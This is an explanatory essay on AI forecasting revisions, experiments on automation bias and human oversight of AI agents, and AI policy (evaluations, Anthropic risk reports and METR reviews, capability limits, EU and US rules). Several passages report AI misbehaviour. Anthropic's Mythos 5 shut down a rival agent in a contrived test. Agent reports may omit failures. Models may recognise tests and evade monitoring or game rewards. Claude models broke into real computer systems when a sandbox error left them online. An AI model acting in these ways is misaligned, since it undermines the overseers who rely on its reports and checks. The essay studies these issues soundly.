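The last revision was the largest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a factor that high by November at below 4%. Lifland's median date for an AI able to replace the best researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027.

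A reasonable forecast can still need a large revision. A good forecaster changes her mind when she gets surprising evidence, and about one in 25 of the events she gives a 4% chance should happen. But she should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because she would then already have a reason to make it. The group moved its dates later and then earlier, which is reassuring. It is less reassuring that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported greater confidence, citing better modelling and evidence, three months before the model proved so far off.

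The new evidence is also uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The group supports its new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 and one to the middle of 2028. Some of them rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be.

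Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that forecasters have overreacted. METR's evidence concerns AI that does AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly accept that such research could speed up, but doubt that this would quickly produce an AI that outperforms experts in every other field, where useful data may be slow to collect. METR's report does not address that doubt. Nobody can score the 2027 forecast until the end of that year.

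### Predicting what AI can do and what it will change

The respondents who predicted FrontierMath results so well underestimated AI revenue by a factor of almost two, even though they were more excited about AI than almost anyone. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Those who explained their revenue forecasts often assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, when it actually grew close to fivefold.

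They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for computer security, 65% for the ability to act without supervision, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. On weapons, many respondents had argued, apparently correctly, that AI would not invent new kinds of threat. They overlooked that AI could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

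A test score is fairly easy to predict because it has a history, a fixed method of measurement and many companies trying to raise it. The effects of a higher score depend on how people respond. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him later explaining that this did not happen because hospitals ordered more scans when AI made them cheaper to read. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to patients.

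Even someone with a perfect forecast of the technology could easily make the first of these mistakes. Suppose AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan. If the number of scans stays the same, hospitals need half as many radiologists. If it doubles, they need as many as before, and if it triples, they need 50% more. Deciding whether to train more radiologists or fewer therefore also requires a forecast of the number of scans.

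The essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that secret methods would give the United States a lasting lead in AI. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judges this wrong, because the best Chinese systems were only about three to six months behind in 2026. The scorecard leaves open the essay's prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, notes that no large effect has appeared. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, similarly argues that the people who said AI would get much better very quickly were correct, but that there is not yet evidence for the claim that it would transform the world.

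One reason may be that tests exaggerate how useful AI is at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions, and about nine minutes at Google. The test-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gaps to about three and four times, which could still mislead a company planning its staffing.

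Errors of this kind can make people too confident or too worried about their control. A government that expects a dangerous ability in 2030 may think it has time to correct mistakes and plan to have safeguards ready by 2029. If the ability arrives in 2027, those safeguards will not be ready. Another government may correctly predict when the ability will arrive but wrongly assume that it will immediately put millions of people out of work, and so ban a product that its hospitals could have used to read more scans.

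## Studies of people who use and supervise AI systems

Hospitals that use AI to read scans usually want a doctor to check the results. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can override or stop it. Organisations rely on oversight because they can't foresee every mistake a system will make. Researchers can test whether oversight gives organisations the control they expect by counting how many of the system's mistakes people catch.

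### What a supervisor has to do

To stop an error, a supervisor must notice it, understand it, have enough time to act, and have a working way to stop or override the system. Suppose she notices 80% of errors, understands 80% of those she notices, and has time to act on 80% of those she understands, and the override works 95% of the time. She will stop 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 49%, of the errors. A manager who has tested only the override may expect her to stop nearly all of them.

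The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives examples of how human oversight of technology can fail. Military systems can cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to seconds, which leaves the person making the final decision little time to think. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Drivers have also followed satellite navigation into rivers.

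These drivers may have shown automation bias, which means trusting a machine with too little checking. This bias can lead to errors of commission, such as when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose because a computer recommended it, and errors of omission, such as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the computer gave no warning. Recent experiments with chatbots mainly test for errors of commission.

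### Wrong answers and false confidence

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. Their business school, Wharton (2026), describes their theory that AI has become a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation.

Their experiments used seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

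| | Working alone | Chatbot gives right answer | Chatbot gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems on which people consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of consultations in which they followed it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half the problems wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of its influence. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.528).

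Access to the chatbot still helped on average. With the chatbot wrong about half the time, people who could use it got about 51% of the problems right, five points more than people working alone. On these figures, a chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the scale is read as a percentage, people were about 20 points too confident without the chatbot and 26 points too confident with it.

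Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, for a total of 1,372 participants. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy both when people were short of time and when they were paid for correct answers and told after each problem whether they were right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

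Shaw and Nave think cognitive surrender goes beyond automation bias because people stop deliberating altogether. But their experiments recorded people's answers, not their reasoning, so the results can't show whether someone stopped thinking or thought about the problem and still chose the tempting answer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

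In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to reply, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

People with access to the AI also gave fewer correct answers. In the conditions without payment, accuracy was 27.5% among people working alone and 9.2% among those with AI. Accuracy would not have fallen if people had followed the AI only when they would otherwise have been wrong or declined to answer, so some must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone.

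One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, people working alone had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, while those with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right. Access to the AI therefore widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 2 points to about 66.

Other participants in the same experiment earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, it paid participants to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. People with AI declined 2% and got 17% of all questions right, so they lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question. People working alone declined 21%, got 33% right and lost about 1.3 cents per question.

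Payment had a clearer effect when the researchers reminded people of the rules before every question. People with AI then declined 8% of questions, compared with 2% without payment, and gave more correct answers (16% compared with 11%). They also consulted the AI less often. But people working alone under the same rules declined 41% of questions. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

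Capraro told IBM that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. The experiments didn't include a human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer more to AI than to someone who sounds like a film expert.

Participants also could not easily tell that this AI was bad at these questions. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered most of them correctly, although all three failed on the hardest. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people struggle to recognise wrong answers than that consulting AI is foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

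### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An AI system can give reasons for its answer or state how likely it is to be right, which might help a supervisor spot mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with university students. In one experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the admission test for American law schools and saw an AI's answer to each. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

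| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI alone scored 60%, and only the students who read its explanations did better. Students who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, which raised the score by 11 points, but they also rejected 37.5% of its right answers, which lowered it by 22.5 points. They would have scored higher by accepting every answer. In these cases, people trusted their own judgement too much, which is the opposite of automation bias.

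A supervisor's value therefore depends partly on how good the AI is. Suppose students who read the AI's explanations kept agreeing with 89.2% of its right answers and correcting 47.5% of its mistakes. They would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy to 87%. People would probably defer more to a better AI, which would reduce this loss, but they might also catch fewer mistakes. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but a supervisor who causes many small delays may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

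The AI's explanations were less helpful in visual puzzles, where 100 students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. Students who read an explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. But the differences between the forms of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers, so the experiment can't establish whether explanations made mistakes harder to spot.

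In a smaller study, 27 students solved similar puzzles in three stages. When they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence did not rise. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve further, at 48.8%.

### Tasks designed to make AI fail

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged for the AI to make mistakes.

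| | How often the AI was wrong | How the researchers arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | About half the time | Hidden instructions to the chatbot |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly always | Questions the AI usually got wrong, and stored wrong answers |
| Cohen and colleagues | 40% of the time | Selected questions |

These experiments measure what people do when an AI makes a mistake, but they can't show how often people accept mistakes in ordinary use. If people accept 80% of an AI's wrong answers, they will accept a wrong answer in 1.6% of cases when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and in 40% of cases when it is wrong half the time.

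The share of mistakes that people accept may also differ outside the laboratory. Someone who uses the same system every day can learn where it fails, which participants could hardly do in six or ten questions. But an inspector who has checked 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and may stop looking closely. The experiments could therefore understate or overstate how well supervisors catch mistakes.

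### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study of 16 experienced software developers who completed 246 tasks from their own work. The researchers did not arrange for the AI to fail. They used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developers could use AI for each task.

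The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They were always free to ignore the AI, so they could have avoided the delay if they had known about it.

That trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and its result is now mainly of historical interest. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero (METR, 2026). The true improvement was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial that they did not want to do without AI.

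A participant in the first trial had done the same, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, because he didn't want to risk losing access to AI on tasks that felt important or daunting. Such choices make it hard to tell how much AI helps, and METR regards its second trial as only very weak evidence of the size of the effect.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would once have taken a day, but the chart may not be worth much. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

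Seven people gave especially high estimates of the increase in value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. This is a reason not to rely on people's own reports, though it does not show that the typical estimate is wrong. The first trial is good evidence that developers overrated AI's benefits in early 2025, but nobody has measured the gap as well with current tools.

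### The case that AI agents weaken oversight

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages, instead of answering one question at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make supervision harder and people worse at it.

People who use an AI agent have to approve its actions while doing their own jobs. Requests for approval can come so often that people stop reading them and may start approving them out of habit. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them, and its reports may leave out failures.

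*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how developers supervise coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the faults someone thought to test for.

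Mitchell and colleagues also apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Shaw and Nave cite research that provides some evidence of this effect in doctors who used AI during endoscopy. Repeatedly relying on the AI's recommendations could make the doctors worse at diagnosis without it.

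Poor supervision could make the agents worse, because companies often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. Suppose users approve 70% of plans that mention a serious risk and 95% of otherwise identical plans that don't. Training on those approvals would favour plans that leave out the risk, although nobody intended this.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from chatbots, older kinds of automation and people's own accounts of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training problem as a potential one. Measuring the overall effect would require following people who supervise agents for months and regularly testing how many mistakes they catch.

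One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. A counterargument is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Aviation partly supports the objection. The Straits Times notes that pilots learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. But airlines had decades to develop this training, much longer than an office has when it adopts a new agent every few months.

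### Better interfaces, limited permissions and planned inspection

Mitchell and colleagues think better interfaces are necessary but insufficient. Their proposals include asking supervisors to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and grouping related actions so that people can review them together. Cohen and colleagues' experiments suggest that designers should test such changes for each kind of task, since the AI's explanations clearly helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles. People may also dislike interfaces that make them think harder.

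Organisations can also change the supervisor's job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, regular practice without AI, and rewards for careful checking instead of fast output. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments give modest support for rewards. Payments made people with AI more accurate, though they were much less willing to decline than people without it.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the supervisor finds. If she expects to find 18 out of 20 but finds 14, she has overestimated her detection rate by 20 percentage points. Twenty errors give only a rough measure, since finding 14 is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 88%. Employers could also misuse the results to judge staff, which might teach supervisors to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

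In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) would rely less on monitoring agents as they work and more on setting rules beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards. Supervisors would still be able to intervene when the rules call for it. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and checking every step of an agent's work defeats the purpose of using one.

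Their example is an agent that handles the letters and emails of the head of a research group. If it deals with 40 messages an hour and she spends 30 seconds checking each, checking takes 20 minutes of every hour. Instead, she could tell it to pass on only messages from journalists or about unpublished work. If that leaves four messages an hour, she can spend two minutes on each and still save 12 minutes. She can then read the agent's records every Friday and improve the rules.

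This approach requires more foresight. If she doesn't realise a student's routine question could reveal an unpublished result, her rules may not cover it, and she can't take the reply back on Friday. Baum and colleagues list other possible failures, such as an agent that breaks a clear rule or an inspection that misses what went wrong. They also discuss the danger that setting rules could itself create an illusion of control.

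Limiting an agent's permissions requires less foresight about which mistakes it will make. An agent without access to a bank account can't make a payment from it, whether or not anyone is watching, but it also can't use the account to pay legitimate bills. Limiting permissions is therefore most useful for preventing harms that would be hard to undo, while later inspection is better suited to mistakes that people can easily correct.

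These arrangements also affect who is responsible. The Straits Times cites Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person who made the last decision takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. A clerk who approves hundreds of actions a day may have had no realistic chance of spotting the bad one. Baum and colleagues would instead hold the person who set the rules responsible for the results, even if that person did nothing wrong, because they had an opportunity to take precautions.

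### What European law asks of supervisors

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and intervene in its operation.

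These requirements cover noticing a problem, understanding it, and having the power to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this for every decision. An employer could install a working stop button and warn staff about automation bias, but still give them ten seconds to check each case. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance and inspecting the results could count as oversight under Article 14.

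The high-risk rules do not apply yet because a change to the law in July 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for stand-alone systems, used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will apply from 2 August 2028.

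Even then, they will not cover every system in use. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore keep using a recruitment system released in early 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as the system's design did not change significantly.

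## Rules for powerful AI when foresight is limited

Article 14 applies once a company has built a high-risk system and an employer wants to use it. Governments also have to decide what companies may build and release, often before anyone knows how a new system will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this an evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

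In Collingridge's dilemma of control, a government that waits at least learns more about a technology's effects. Asbestos was the same mineral in 1955 as in 1930, so a study of its effects stayed relevant. By the time a two-year study of an AI system is finished, the maker may have replaced the system. Some findings will carry over to later systems, but proof that one model can't help build a weapon doesn't cover the next model. A government therefore gains less by waiting with AI than with a substance like asbestos.

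### How much evidence a rule needs

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI rules on credible evidence and use rules to produce more of it. They propose that governments encourage companies to test systems before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

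Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. A high standard of evidence favours risks that are easy to measure and have happened before, so governments may neglect new ones. Companies can also use calls for better evidence to delay rules, as Casper and colleagues think they did over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s.

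Both products turned out to be harmful, so we can't tell from these cases how often a request for more evidence is a delaying tactic. But the argument doesn't depend on them. Suppose a regulator can act only on proof of harm, and the company holds most of the data. A study that finds no harm gains the company little, because it could already sell the product. A study that finds harm could force it to stop selling the product. The company therefore has a reason not to run the study, and without one the regulator is less likely to have the proof it needs to act.

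The two papers recommend similar first steps. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulators, all meant to help people find, study and debate the risks of AI. Little evidence is enough to justify such rules, because reporting test results is a small burden on a company even if the risk proves small. It is harder to say what companies should be allowed to do while the evidence is coming in.

### Evaluations and risk reports

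Developers try to foresee what a system will do by running evaluations, which test its abilities and behaviour. Anthropic has acknowledged that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. A model that responds well to the first message of a conversation may respond badly by the fifth.

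A model can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. If it completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a model given a million such tasks a day would fail seriously about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can tell them apart.

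Every few months, Anthropic combines evaluations with other evidence in a risk report under its own safety policy. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change this policy at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend. The Japanese news site ITmedia describes one of the tests behind the change. Several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The researchers had created extreme conditions to provoke bad behaviour, so the test does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

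Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm anyway. A simplified version of this argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(model is misaligned) × P(it is capable of causing a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

With invented figures of 5%, 2% and 20%, the risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

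METR published an outside assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

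In the numerical example, a reviewer with these doubts would trust the 2% chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, but not the other two figures. Suppose the chance of misalignment were really 50% and the chance that safeguards fail 80%. The risk would still be only 0.8%, because the model is so unlikely to be capable enough. If a later model had a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk would be 20%. A poor understanding of misalignment and safeguards can therefore go unnoticed until models become more capable.

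Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

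In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which would mean the company missed a signal it had chosen in advance.

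For the November work, METR saw far more internal data, but readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing it could make the risk worse. A government evaluator with legal access could see the evidence without publishing it, though the public would still have to trust the evaluator.

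### Approval before release

A government that learns of a danger needs the power to act on it. Three major proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

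Requiring approval changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests show that 30 of 100 models are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 60. Companies can release 90 models if the government must prove danger before blocking one, but only 30 if companies must prove safety. The release of those 60 models therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, which would matter much less if the tests were better.

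Amodei has supported giving the government power to block model releases. Nathan Calvin, a critic, complained that a draft bill from Anthropic seemed to set an enormously high bar for using such a power. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. A regulator that may block a model only after meeting an almost impossible standard has a pseudo-option, like a supervisor whose stop button doesn't work.

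Approval at release also comes after a company has begun using its own model. According to Amodei, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. A rule that covered only general release would not have applied to Anthropic's internal use during those months. Evaluators inside the company could have watched that use, but their tests would have had the same gaps as everyone else's.

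### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under the proposal, which has not been adopted, companies could pass the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and would then face a new limit.

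*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the concern behind such limits as a difference between AI's capability to do things with serious consequences and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The difference widens if capability grows faster than control, although control may remain adequate for a while if it was more than adequate at the start. There is no agreed measure of either, and a limit on capability requires a measure of at least capability.

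OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. If it gives the piece that actually comes next a probability *p*, then:

loss = the average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better prediction lowers perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that the measure allows comparisons between developers. One METR employee thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

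Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. A model can become much more capable during this stage while its pretraining loss stays the same. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI.

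| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If they design the rewards badly, a model may learn to get a high score in ways nobody wanted. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining behaved better, but this only weakly supports the argument because those models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

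Kaplan partly accepts the counterargument that a limit on pretraining might keep models easier to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, and a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The limit could still be useful even though companies could get around it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable models with the same perplexity and found that their capabilities had risen 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, progress that now takes 12 months would take at most about 23 months under a fixed limit. Ivanov is unsure that they would, because a limit would lead companies to put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

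According to IT之家, Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including scores from fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number. It would also be harder to agree on, because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors and each knows roughly how a given rule would affect the other.

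Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The article objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training was supposed to start, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Outside auditors with access to the training records could answer much of the first objection but not the second, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful.

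Another common objection to slowing down is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have fewer new models to learn from. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying public releases would probably preserve the lead, though it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

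These proposals come from people who expect to be able to manage the risk. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. METR's October review gives some reason for doubt, because its reviewers did not attribute the low risk mainly to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

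### Incident reports, audits and withdrawal

State laws deal mostly with noticing and correcting mistakes. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at about the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028.

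A reporting deadline helps only after the company has noticed a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times that Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records in July. The search missed some records, so the company did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

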